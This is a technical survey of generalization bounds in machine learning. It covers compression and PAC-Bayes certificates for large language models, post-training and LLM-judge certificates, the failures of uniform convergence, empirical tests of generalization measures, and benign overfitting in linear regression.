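The token-level bounds loosen as models grow because the code length grows with the number of weights. LLaMA2-70B takes about 140 billion bits to encode, so the square root in its penalty is √(140 billion × ln 2 / 2.4 trillion), or 0.20. If the loss has a range of about 18 bits, the penalty is 3.6 bits, more than half of the bound. The same calculation gives 1.1 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model.

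These certificates reflect more than word frequencies. Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table indexed by the last few tokens. The best chain had a bound of 10.5 bits on OpenWebText, compared with 7.6 for the small GPT-2. Chains that look further back had worse bounds because their tables take more bits to describe.

Lotfi and colleagues did not know what text the LLaMA models had been trained on, but the compression penalty makes the bound valid even if that text included all of Amber.

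Counting tokens gives a narrower guarantee. The bound limits the average loss when the contexts in the corpus stay fixed and only the next token is redrawn, so it doesn't cover new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a low loss still requires real generalization, because most contexts have many plausible next tokens and a model cannot predict them all from memory. They also approximated this loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. The correlation is weak support, since nearly every measure of quality improves with size in that family.

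In principle, a model can predict much worse on new documents than in old contexts. It could store a fingerprint of every training document, check the opening of any text it reads, and predict nonsense from then on if it finds no match. Ten bits per document are enough to recognize the training documents with about 1% false matches. If the average document has a thousand tokens, the fingerprints add a hundredth of a bit per token to the model's description. The token-level bound would hardly change, although the model fails on 99% of new documents. The document-level bound would give no guarantee for this model, because ten bits per document are enough to make that bound vacuous. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a model, but that is a belief about training that the token-level certificate does not support.

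### Compute-optimal models

A developer with a fixed computing budget must divide it between a larger model and more training text. According to the widely used Chinchilla scaling laws, the best division is about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model trained this way is called compute-optimal. At a fixed number of bits per weight, its code length per training token is the same at every model size.

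Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a tighter token-level bound and applied it to such models. Let D be the number of training tokens and L the code length in bits, and write C for the code length per token in nats, which is L ln 2 / D plus a negligible term for the confidence level. With high probability, the expected loss of the smoothed and quantized model, again over the contexts in the training data, is at most

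training loss of the original model + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

The quantization gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights. C ln V and √(2C) together account for the range of the loss and the loss added by smoothing, for a well-chosen α. Σ measures the variation of the loss, and is larger when the actual losses differ more from the loss expected at each position under the model's own probabilities.

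The new bound is tighter because it multiplies √C only by Σ and √2, which are much smaller than the full range of the loss that multiplies √C in the bound from Azuma's inequality. The large factor ln V multiplies C itself. At 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per parameter, C is 0.139. With a loss range of 13 nats, the older penalty would be about 3.4 nats, and the new one is a little over 2 nats.

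Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They chose versions trained on close to 20 tokens per parameter, quantized them to 4 bits and set the confidence at 99%. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it did not quantize properly. The bounds improved with model size because the training loss, Σ and the quantization gap all fell. Σ was about 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54) for a model with N parameters. The largest term, C ln V, did not fall because the number of bits per weight was fixed.

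Four bits per weight may greatly overstate what a model has learned, so Finzi and colleagues also used the model's losses throughout training to estimate how much information training had put into the weights. This estimate grew only as about the square root of N, so C would shrink as models grow. But at the sizes they tested, the estimate was higher than the 4-bit count. A certificate also requires an actual code from which the model can be rebuilt, and the estimate isn't the length of such a code.

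### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) provides such a code. The code describes a model, the student, by recording how to repeat its training. A second model, the teacher, trains on real text in the usual way. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained student, training settings and random seed. Each training step then works as follows.

1. The student generates a long list of candidate batches of text. The receiver has the same student and the same seed, so it can generate the same list.
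2. The sender picks one candidate with the help of the teacher. The rule for picking makes the chosen batch statistically equivalent to a sample from the teacher. In the simplest version, the sender goes down the list and accepts a candidate with a probability proportional to the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's.
3. The sender records the chosen candidate's position in the list.
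4. Sender and receiver both train their students on the chosen batch, so the two copies remain identical.

The recorded positions are the whole code. The receiver needs neither the teacher nor any real text.

If Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P is the student's, recording a pick takes about KL(Q‖P) bits. Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no", the student gives each a probability of 50%, and the teacher gives "yes" 80%. The divergence is 0.28 bits, whereas recording a particular token drawn from the teacher takes an average of 0.72 bits even with the best possible code. When student and teacher agree, the first candidate can be used and the divergence is zero. Each pick also has an overhead of a few bits, which hardly matters with batches of more than 100,000 tokens.

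An older method, prequential coding, also describes a model through its training, but it records the real training text exactly. Unpredictable words therefore make the description longer even when the model learns nothing from them. In tests with 100-million-parameter models, requential coding used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as prequential coding.

The full procedure is infeasible at this scale because the sender would need about 2^KL candidates at every step. Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher, which gives training runs with the same distribution, and add up the divergences to calculate the code length. This is valid because the bound only requires that a code of known length exists. The true length varies around the calculated one, but they estimate that for a 100-million-parameter run it is less than 1% longer with 99% probability.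 The calculation takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Qiu and colleagues shorten the code in two ways. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to follow. They also occasionally reset the teacher to the student's weights and retrain it on real text until it regains its earlier loss. The student is paused during this retraining, so the retraining adds nothing to the code.

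Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the code took about 1 bit per parameter, and this number fell as the models grew. The resulting bound was better than the 4-bit bound of Finzi and colleagues, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that quantization did not reduce accuracy.

### The bound worked through

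For the student, the gap between the training loss and the certified loss is at most

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C.

With 20 tokens per parameter and *b* bits per parameter, C is *b* ln 2 / 20. GPT-2's vocabulary gives ln V = 10.8. For a billion parameters, the formula that Finzi and colleagues fitted to the Pythia models gives Σ = 0.385. They use about 0.1 in a rough example, but the fitted value never falls below 0.27. All the terms below except C are in nats per token.

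| Bits per parameter | C | C ln V | (Σ + √2)√C | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.139 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

Finzi and colleagues give about 2 nats as a typical training loss. The certified loss would then be about 4.2 nats at 4 bits per parameter and 2.7 nats at 1 bit, both far below the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. The gaps between certified and training loss are still large. With a gap of 2.17 nats, the typical probability of the correct token could be one-ninth of what it is on the training data, and with a gap of 0.71 nats, it could be half. The actual gap between training loss and loss on new text is extremely small when a model sees each text only once.

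Held-out documents give a better certificate here too. Smoothing the model with α = 0.01 limits the loss to a range of 15.4 nats, so with 10,000 held-out documents, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is 0.19 nats. Smoothing adds 0.01 nats. The total of 0.2 nats is less than a third of the best figure in the table, and the certificate covers new documents instead of old contexts.

Qiu and colleagues state that the requential code describes only the student, so its certificate also doesn't cover the teacher, which a developer would normally deploy because it learned from the real text. The two models have similar average losses on real text but could still differ greatly on rare inputs. To use the certificate, the developer has to deploy the student, with smoothing. For a finished model from elsewhere, the developer would likewise have to train a student to imitate it, and the certificate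 would cover only that student.

### Certificates for post-training

Most models are trained further before anyone uses them, and this later stage is easier to certify. If the pretrained model is fixed before the new examples are drawn, the code only has to describe what changed. These certificates usually concern an error rate, which is already bounded between 0 and 1. They count each whole prompt as one example, so they cover new prompts from the same distribution.

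A developer who changes only the prompt, the instructions placed before each input, can describe the change in few bits. A prompt of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary takes 312 bits. With 10,000 labelled examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is 10.5 percentage points. The developer can also let a language model assign the code lengths, which gives fluent prompts shorter codes. At 4 bits per token, the penalty drops to 5.4 points. *Understanding Prompt Engineering May Not Require Rethinking Generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies bounds of this kind for models that combine images and text.

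In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems, and training reinforces the successful attempts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives a lower bound on the accuracy of a model trained this way.

They first had to deal with the randomness of the answers, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding random numbers from a particular distribution to the scores of all tokens and taking the highest. The answer is then fully determined by the prompt, the model and the random numbers. Because the random numbers do not depend on the model, the theorem can treat them as part of the data. For *m* prompts with *n* answers each, the penalty is

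(1 + 1/√n) · √( (L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with 4 billion parameters. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA update. A student then learned from the teacher's token-by-token feedback on the student's own answers, using a much smaller kind of update, which they rounded to five levels. The student's update was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Using the small update in reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

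The results cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. At 95% confidence, the certified accuracy was 9–51% above the measured accuracy of the original model and within 6–11% of the student's, but further from the teacher's. Outside the database task, the penalty for generalizing to new prompts was 7–8%, and distillation and rounding reduced accuracy by another 6–11%. The 7–8% penalty is consistent with a very small update, since 6,000 bits give a penalty of 7.6 points on the 456,285 mathematics problems.

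With datasets this large, a developer seems to have little reason not to hold some problems out. Holding out 4,096 mathematics problems, less than 1% of the total, would give a margin of 1.9 points. Those problems could also be used to certify the more accurate teacher, without compression. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measure the student's accuracy on only 4,096 training prompts, and the allowance for that step alone is 2.2 points. Their bound for deployment on a different distribution requires fresh labelled examples from that distribution, so it is a held-out bound.

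The certificate also assumes that prompts are independent. The database task has 2.5 million synthetic questions but only 16,583 databases, about 150 questions per database. The certificate applies to more questions from the same generator, but a company with its own database needs a model that generalizes to new databases. For that purpose, the number of independent examples is closer to 16,583, and the penalty for an update of 6,000 bits would be at least 35 points.

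**Judges.** An LLM judge reads a prompt and another model's response and makes a decision, such as whether the response is safe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies five such judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, after further training on each of four safety datasets. It bounds the share of wrong decisions and the Brier risk, which is the mean squared error of the judge's stated probabilities. Each certificate covers a single deterministic judge, as a developer would deploy it.

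Their best method, LoRA-GT, shares a few trainable numbers across the weight matrices of each layer and a single rounding scale across the whole network. Its smallest update to an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits. LoRA-GT gave the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss, while the bounds for ordinary LoRA were always vacuous. On BeaverTails, a dataset of 300,567 labelled examples, the certified error rates were between 16.9% and 22.6%. The measured error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary LoRA.

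Lamb and colleagues see the main benefit where labels are scarce. Their smallest dataset, Egida, has 792 examples. By their formula, a judge with an 80-bit update and a 10% training error would be certified to have an error of at most about 27%, at 95% confidence. If the developer held out 200 of the examples and the judge had a 10% error on those, a Chernoff bound would give about 16%. Training on those 200 examples as well would probably improve an 80-bit update very little. On BeaverTails, by contrast, the penalty for 80 bits is only about one percentage point, so the certificate is nearly as tight as a held-out one would be.

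Lamb and colleagues also require the pretrained model to be independent of the examples used in the certificate, a condition that applies equally to the bounds for prompts and reinforcement learning. Many of the datasets in these experiments are public. If a developer had already used some of the same examples in pretraining, the code for the update would leave out part of what the model had learned from them, and the certificate would be invalid. Outsiders usually can't check this, because few developers publish their training data. Examples collected after the pretrained model was finished would meet the condition.

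The judge's certificate also holds only for responses from a fixed source. If the monitored model, its system prompt, its sampling settings or the mix of users' prompts changes, the developer has to compute a new certificate with new labelled responses.

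## Do the existing bounds explain why deep learning generalizes?

Most published bounds for deep networks are vacuous, so they certify nothing. By Nagarajan's standard, they could still explain generalization if they rose and fell with the true generalization gap. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) describes a similar defence as a "standard retort": the constants are loose, and a bound is meant to reveal qualitative effects or suggest better training methods.

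Experimenters can test the defence by changing something that affects the true gap, such as the amount of training data, and watching the bound.

### Bounds that grow with more data

After the random-label experiment, theorists looked for measures of complexity that depend on the trained weights instead of the number of parameters. Many bounds use norms, which measure the size of the weights. The weights of one layer form a matrix, and its spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. The product of these norms over all layers limits how much a change in the input can change the network's output. Many bounds also include the distance between the trained weights and their random starting values. They usually divide by the margin, which is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class.

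In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter list five requirements for an explanatory bound. It should be numerically small, vary with width and depth as the true generalization gap does, apply to the network that ordinary training produces, and grow with the share of random labels in the training data. It should also shrink as fast as the test error does when training data is added. They knew of no bound that met the first four together, and researchers had largely overlooked the fifth.

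They tested the fifth by training five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST digits. They stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10, so that the runs would be comparable. The test error fell in proportion to *m*^(−0.43), where *m* is the number of training examples, so it was about 11 times smaller with the largest training set than with the smallest. Two prominent norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as *m*^0.68, or at least about 43-fold over the same range.

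The growth comes from the weights. The product of the five spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to *m*, and the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4. One of the bounds divides each layer's distance by that layer's spectral norm, multiplies the resulting overall distance by the product of the norms, and divides by √m. If the five spectral norms grow equally, each grows as m^0.2, so the bound should grow as m^(1 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.5), or m^0.7, which is close to the measured rate.

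These networks were trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Nagarajan and Kolter still regard the breakdown as a sign of a fundamental problem. A bound based on the number of parameters at least shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. Replacing the parameter count with norms made the numerator depend on m too, and this dependence can outweigh the √m in the denominator.

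### How uniform convergence fails for an accurate model

Better norms might fix these particular bounds, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for a case in which no choice of norm could help. They found one in a linear classifier.

Each input consists of a signal and noise. The signal is 2y**u**, where *y* is the label (+1 or −1) and **u** is a fixed vector whose squared length is 1/m. The noise is D independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 32/D, unrelated to the label, where D is much larger than *m*. The classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Its signal weights are then 2m**u**, and its noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

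An input's score is its dot product with the weights, multiplied by the correct label. A positive score means the prediction is correct. The signal always contributes 2m**u** · 2**u** = 4. On a new input, the noise contributes a sum of *m* unrelated products, which has mean zero and standard deviation 32√(m/D), or about 1 with 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates. On a training example, the sum also includes the product of the example's noise with itself, which is about 32.

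| Input | Signal | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise multiplied by −1 | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies about one new example in 26,000. But if someone flips the sign of the noise in every training example, the classifier gets all of them wrong.

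This flipped dataset makes uniform convergence useless here. A uniform convergence bound may fail on only a single set of datasets, with total probability δ. On every other dataset, it must hold for every model in the class. A smaller class gives a tighter bound, so Nagarajan and Kolter use the smallest class possible, which contains only the models that this training method produces from the remaining datasets.

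Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so the flipped copy of a random dataset has the same distribution as the dataset itself. With δ = 5%, a random dataset has at most a 5% chance of being ignored, and so does its flipped copy. So for at least 90% of datasets, neither the dataset nor its flipped copy is ignored. Nearly all of these datasets produce a classifier that is accurate on new data and wrong on the whole flipped copy. In each such case, the classifier belongs to the class, and the flipped copy is a dataset on which the bound must hold. The classifier's population risk is almost 0 and its empirical risk on the flipped copy is 1, so the bound must be almost 1.

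Each classifier has only a few bad datasets, but this doesn't improve the bound, because the bound has to exclude the same datasets for all classifiers, and nearly every dataset is bad for some classifier in the class. A standard norm-based bound shows the same problem. It is proportional to the length of the weight vector divided by √m, but the accumulated noise makes that length grow as √m, so more data never improves the bound.

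### The hypersphere experiment

Nagarajan and Kolter looked for a similar effect in ordinary network training, not just in a linear classifier with a million coordinates of pure noise. They generated data with 1,000 coordinates, in which one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. They then trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units by stochastic gradient descent on m examples, with m ranging from 4,096 to 65,536, again until it classified 99% of them with a margin of 10. The test error fell roughly as 1/√m, or by a factor of about four over this range.

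They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points have the same distribution as the originals, because both classes are uniform on their spheres. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were about 60,000. The rest of the argument is the same as for the linear classifier.

Plots of the decision boundary show why. Around each training point, the boundary bulges far enough to cover both spheres, so moving the point by 0.1 doesn't change the prediction. A new point is typically about 1.4 away from any training point, well outside the bulges, where the boundary runs between the spheres as it should. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that gradient descent generally finds boundaries like this, simple on a large scale but with tiny fluctuations around the training data. The large-scale simplicity would explain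 the low test error, but the fluctuations would prevent uniform convergence bounds from accounting for it.

The linear result is a theorem, but the hypersphere result depends on measurements of trained networks. Neither shows that uniform convergence fails on photographs, where nobody knows an exact way to turn a training set into an equally likely set that the network misclassifies. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open the possibility that uniform convergence works when training explicitly penalizes large weights.

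### One-sided bounds and error-free models

The classifier does far worse on the flipped dataset than on new data. This gap is harmless, because users worry about a model doing worse on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument would not apply to a one-sided bound, which only limits how far the population risk can exceed the empirical risk. They answer that existing techniques bound the gap in both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually stated as one-sided, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that these bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples.

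A tight one-sided bound exists for the linear example, but it is circular. Every classifier in the smallest class has a population risk close to zero, so its population risk can't exceed its empirical risk by much. Proving this requires knowing that training always produces accurate classifiers, which is what the bound was supposed to explain. A useful one-sided bound would have to derive the low risk from some other property of the class.

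Bounds for the realizable case also avoid this problem. They assume that some model in the class makes no errors, and they cover only models with zero training error. The flipped dataset is then irrelevant, because the classifier's error on it is 100% and the bound does not apply to that pair. The compression bound for models without training errors avoids the problem for the same reason.

A bound can still be poor when the theorem doesn't apply to it. For linear classifiers without training errors, the classical margin bound is of order (r/γ)²/m, where *r* is the typical length of an input and γ is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. In the example, *r* is √32. The weights have length √(36m) and training examples score about 36, so γ is about 6/√m. The bound is then about 32/36, or 0.89, for every *m*, and the omitted constants and logarithms make it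 larger.

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine, a linear method that chooses the error-free boundary with the largest margin, to show where such bounds do help. When there are many more examples than dimensions, the number of dimensions is enough to explain the method's success. If someone keeps adding dimensions and the method works equally well, that explanation fails. The margin can then explain the success instead, provided that the data leave a wide gap between the classes.

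They also warn against reading too much into the norm of the learned weights. A valid bound for this method grows with the norm and may even match the risk. But doubling the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any prediction. The norm reflects how the data and the training method interacted, so it can predict the risk without causing it.

### Uniform convergence for a surrogate model

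Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexamples but still find a use for uniform convergence. They apply it to a surrogate, a second model that resembles the trained one but depends less closely on the training data. Write R for population risk, R̂ for training error, *h* for the trained model and *s* for the surrogate. The gap of *h* then splits into three parts:

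R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(s)] + [R(s) − R̂(s)] + [R̂(s) − R̂(h)].

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part, the surrogate's own gap. The other two parts compare the surrogate with the trained model, one on new data and one on the training data.

The obvious surrogate in the linear example is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It makes no errors and has only a few weights, so uniform convergence gives it a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter considered this classifier too, but objected that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original generalizes, and that no uniform convergence bound could extend to the original. They are right, but the missing step is just the earlier calculation that the noise shifts a new score by about 1 while the signal contributes 4. Together, the surrogate's bound and this calculation explain why the original classifier generalizes,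 although only the bound uses uniform convergence.

Negrea and colleagues apply this approach to linear regression with more features than examples. Peter Bartlett and colleagues had shown that, when the features satisfy certain conditions, the smallest weights that fit noisy labels exactly can still predict almost as well as the best possible rule. Uniform convergence provably fails for these weights. The surrogate is fitted by the same method to the same inputs, but with the noise removed from the labels. Uniform convergence holds for the surrogate under the same conditions on the features and a limit on the strength of the signal. The difference R(h) − R(s) is the error added by fitting the noise, and Bartlett and colleagues' separate analysis proves that it is small. Uniform convergence therefore explains why the surrogate generalizes, but not the more surprising fact that fitting the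 noise adds so little error.

The choice of surrogate also needs care. If the surrogate doesn't depend on the training data, its class has a single member and uniform convergence holds trivially. The surrogate's expected training error then equals the risk to be explained, so the decomposition is a tautology, as Negrea and colleagues point out.

They explore the middle ground with an artificial classifier of bit strings. It misclassifies a string only if the training set contained that string with every bit flipped. The surrogate averages over classifiers trained on data with some bits of every example replaced at random. For strings of 40 bits and 10,000 training examples, their bound is about 7% if 20 bits are replaced and 0.005% if 30 are. The construction works, but it is hardly needed to prove that the risk is tiny, because the classifier can be wrong on at most 10,000 of about a trillion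 strings.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) examines whether any bound, however it is proved, can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the population risk for every training algorithm and every distribution. The paper studies overparameterized settings, which it defines as those with too few examples for any algorithm to learn every rule that might be true.

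They first consider bounds computed only from the trained model and its training data. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, the model class can label them in every possible way, and a model fits training data covering 500 of them. The true labels of the other 500 might all match the model's predictions, giving it a risk of 0. They might instead be random, in which case the model gets about 250 of them wrong and its risk is about 25%. The bound is the same in both cases because the model and training data are the same, so in at least one case it must differ from the true risk by at least about 12.5 percentage points.

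The general theorem uses the VC dimension of a class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, every estimate computed from the model and the training data can be wrong by about 12.5 points or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

A bound can also take the training algorithm into account. This helps if the algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same model, because its training error is an excellent estimate of its risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how accurately its risk can be estimated. They use parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. If an algorithm can learn a suitable collection of these functions from few examples,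 no estimate of its risk can be accurate to within 25 percentage points for every distribution. An analogous task with 11 possible labels raises the figure to 45 points. Such an algorithm learns from so few examples by favouring some rules over others, and the training data may not show whether the true rule is one it favours.

How much this matters for existing bounds is debatable. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem covers most norm-based bounds, several PAC-Bayes measures and some compression bounds, but accept that other scholars classify them differently. A bound also doesn't need to be tight for coin-toss labels to explain why image classifiers work. The theorem allows a bound to be tight on photographs if something about photographs or the training method makes it so. The compression bound, for example, is tight only when training produces a model with a short description,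 and it does not explain why training would produce one. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that researchers state such assumptions openly and prove bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Several groups have tested many bounds by checking whether they rank trained networks correctly by generalization gap. A loose bound can still pass this test because multiplying a bound by a constant doesn't change the order. The tests also include generalization measures, quantities that should rise with the gap whether or not a theorem supports them.

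In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They varied seven settings: width, depth, batch size, learning rate, optimizer, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They trained every network to the same training loss and computed 40 generalization measures for each.

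Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure orders correctly minus the share that it orders wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. This score can mislead when one setting affects both the measure and the generalization gap. A measure that recorded the network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the scores over all seven settings, which reduced the depth measure's score to 0.11.

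Many norm-based measures ranked networks in the wrong order, especially when training involved more randomness. The product of spectral norms did particularly badly. Sharpness measures, which include some PAC-Bayes bounds, did best. They measure how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Measures of training speed and of the noise in training steps also had some success.

Dziugaite and colleagues accepted the idea of large comparisons but objected to averaging the results, because a theory that predicts the effect of width but gets the effect of depth backwards may still have a respectable average. They therefore scored each measure by its worst result. They compared pairs of settings that differed in only one respect (learning rate, width, depth, training-set size or dataset), trained ten networks with each setting, and recorded how often the measure misjudged which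 network had the larger generalization gap. They left out differences too small to distinguish from chance.

They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks. Each measure was wrong every time in at least one comparison of settings.

- **Training-set size.** Most measures handled this well. Some norm-based bounds grew with more data, mainly in small, shallow networks, which agrees with Nagarajan and Kolter's finding.
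- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth increased from three to four and failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a gap difference large enough to count, because all the networks were already heavily overparameterized. Every measure still failed almost completely in some of these.
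- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

Judging a theory by its worst case is severe, because a theory may fail outside its intended scope and still be useful within it. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge this and use the failures to find where each measure works. The two studies also disagree in places. Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance. Most of the networks Jiang and colleagues trained used dropout and none of those in the other study did, so a measure's success seems to depend on details of training that its theory does not cover.

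### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, reverse the test. They make changes that barely affect the generalization gap and check whether each measure stays stable. They call it fragile if it doesn't.

One of their main examples is the path norm, which many researchers consider the best norm-based measure for modern networks. To compute it, one multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, adds up these products and takes the square root. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily with more data. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, it was around 0.1 and no longer rose or fell consistently as the training set grew. When they reduced Adam's learning rate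 to 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude with more data. The test error hardly differed between the three runs.

The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data, falling slowly with gradient descent and rising about a hundredfold with Adam. In another test, Zhang and Louis replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. Whether the path norm rose or fell as they did this depended on the learning rate.

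In the same paper, Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce the same function at every step even though the weights keep growing under one of them. The theorem applies to networks whose output does not change when all the weights are multiplied by a constant. This is practically true of many modern networks, because they contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. One schedule keeps the learning rate and weight decay constant. The other increases the learning rate exponentially and adjusts the weight decay to match, which makes the weights larger and larger. A measure that depends on the raw size of the weights can therefore grow by orders of magnitude while every prediction stays the same.

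Some measures were stable but uninformative. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the optimizer, but it also doesn't distinguish a network that learned from one that memorized. A standard PAC-Bayes measure changed less with the optimizer than the path norm did, but it had nearly the same value on MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors differed greatly.

Zhang and Louis also examine the compression bounds for image classifiers that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022 and claimed were tight enough to explain generalization. Much of each bound came from the training error of the compressed network, which was large and approached its test error as the training set grew. The original network had almost no training error, so a small gap between the compressed network's training and test errors doesn't explain why the original generalizes. They also object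 that the complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data. This objection seems weaker, because the bound divides that term by the number of examples, so the penalty would shrink even if the term stayed constant.

One bound did track the difficulty of the data. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, and is lower when that probability is higher. It ordered the three datasets correctly, fell along with the error as more data was added, and rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels. Louis had developed this bound earlier with Guillermo Valle-Pérez, so tests by other groups would be valuable. The bound also ignores the optimizer, so it necessarily stays the same when the optimizer changes. The calculation approximates the network as infinitely wide, which leaves out how real networks learn new features from data. The bound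 may therefore explain why an architecture suits a dataset, but not why one way of training it works better than another.

Some researchers would object that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer affects which solution training finds. Zhang and Louis agree that it should when changing the optimizer changes the learned function. They object to measures that change by orders of magnitude when the test error does not.

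### Can an experiment refute a theorem?

One could object to testing bounds by experiment, because a bound is a theorem. If its proof is correct and its assumptions hold, no trained network can refute it, except with the small probability that the theorem allows. A vacuous bound cannot be refuted at all, because it allows any error rate. By this reasoning, bounds make no falsifiable predictions and cannot be scientific explanations.

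Dziugaite and colleagues answer by treating each bound as a rule for predicting which of two networks has the larger gap. The theorem doesn't imply this prediction, because the network with the smaller upper bound may still have the larger gap. Anyone who offers the bound as an explanation therefore has to make the prediction as an extra claim. For instance, a bound based on the number of parameters predicts that widening a network will increase the gap. When wider networks generalize just as well, that prediction is wrong and the bound fails as an explanation, although the theorem is still true.

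However, a bound can rank networks correctly without explaining why they generalize. The error on a large held-out set, for example, would rank them almost perfectly but would not explain why. Dziugaite and colleagues want a theory that makes good predictions across many networks while using as few details of the particular weights and data as possible. None of the 24 measures they tested did this over the full range of settings.

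## Which theories explain generalization without certifying any model?

Some theorists don't use bounds. They choose a model simple enough to analyse, state what the data look like, and calculate the trained model's expected test error. Experiments can contradict this calculation because it gives a specific value rather than an upper limit. But the calculation relies on facts about the data that a developer doesn't have, so it can't certify a particular network.

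### Fitting noise without harm

Bartlett and colleagues found that in linear regression, weights that fit noisy labels exactly can still predict well, an effect called benign overfitting. Whether it occurs depends on the spectrum of the data covariance, which is the set of variances of the inputs along uncorrelated directions.

Suppose each label is a weighted sum of ten strong features, each with variance 1, plus random noise with variance σ². The inputs also have a million weak features, each with variance 0.000001, that are unrelated to the label. All features are independent. Gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting from zero weights, finds the smallest weights that fit every label exactly.

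The weak features absorb the noise in the labels. Each example's weak features form a vector with a squared length of about 1, and the vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. To raise the prediction on one example by *e*, training can add *e* times that example's vector to the weights, which hardly changes the other 999 predictions. Fitting the noise in all 1,000 labels this way gives the weights on the weak features a squared length of about 1,000σ². A new input has unrelated weak features, so the fitted noise shifts its prediction by a random amount with variance 1,000σ² × 0.000001, or 0.001σ².

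For *n* examples and a much larger number D of equally weak features, the same steps give σ²n/D. (If the weak features have different variances, D becomes the square of the variances' sum divided by the sum of their squares.) Estimating the ten useful weights from 1,000 noisy labels adds another 0.01σ². The model makes no training errors, and its expected squared error on new data is only about 1.1% above σ², the minimum for any rule.

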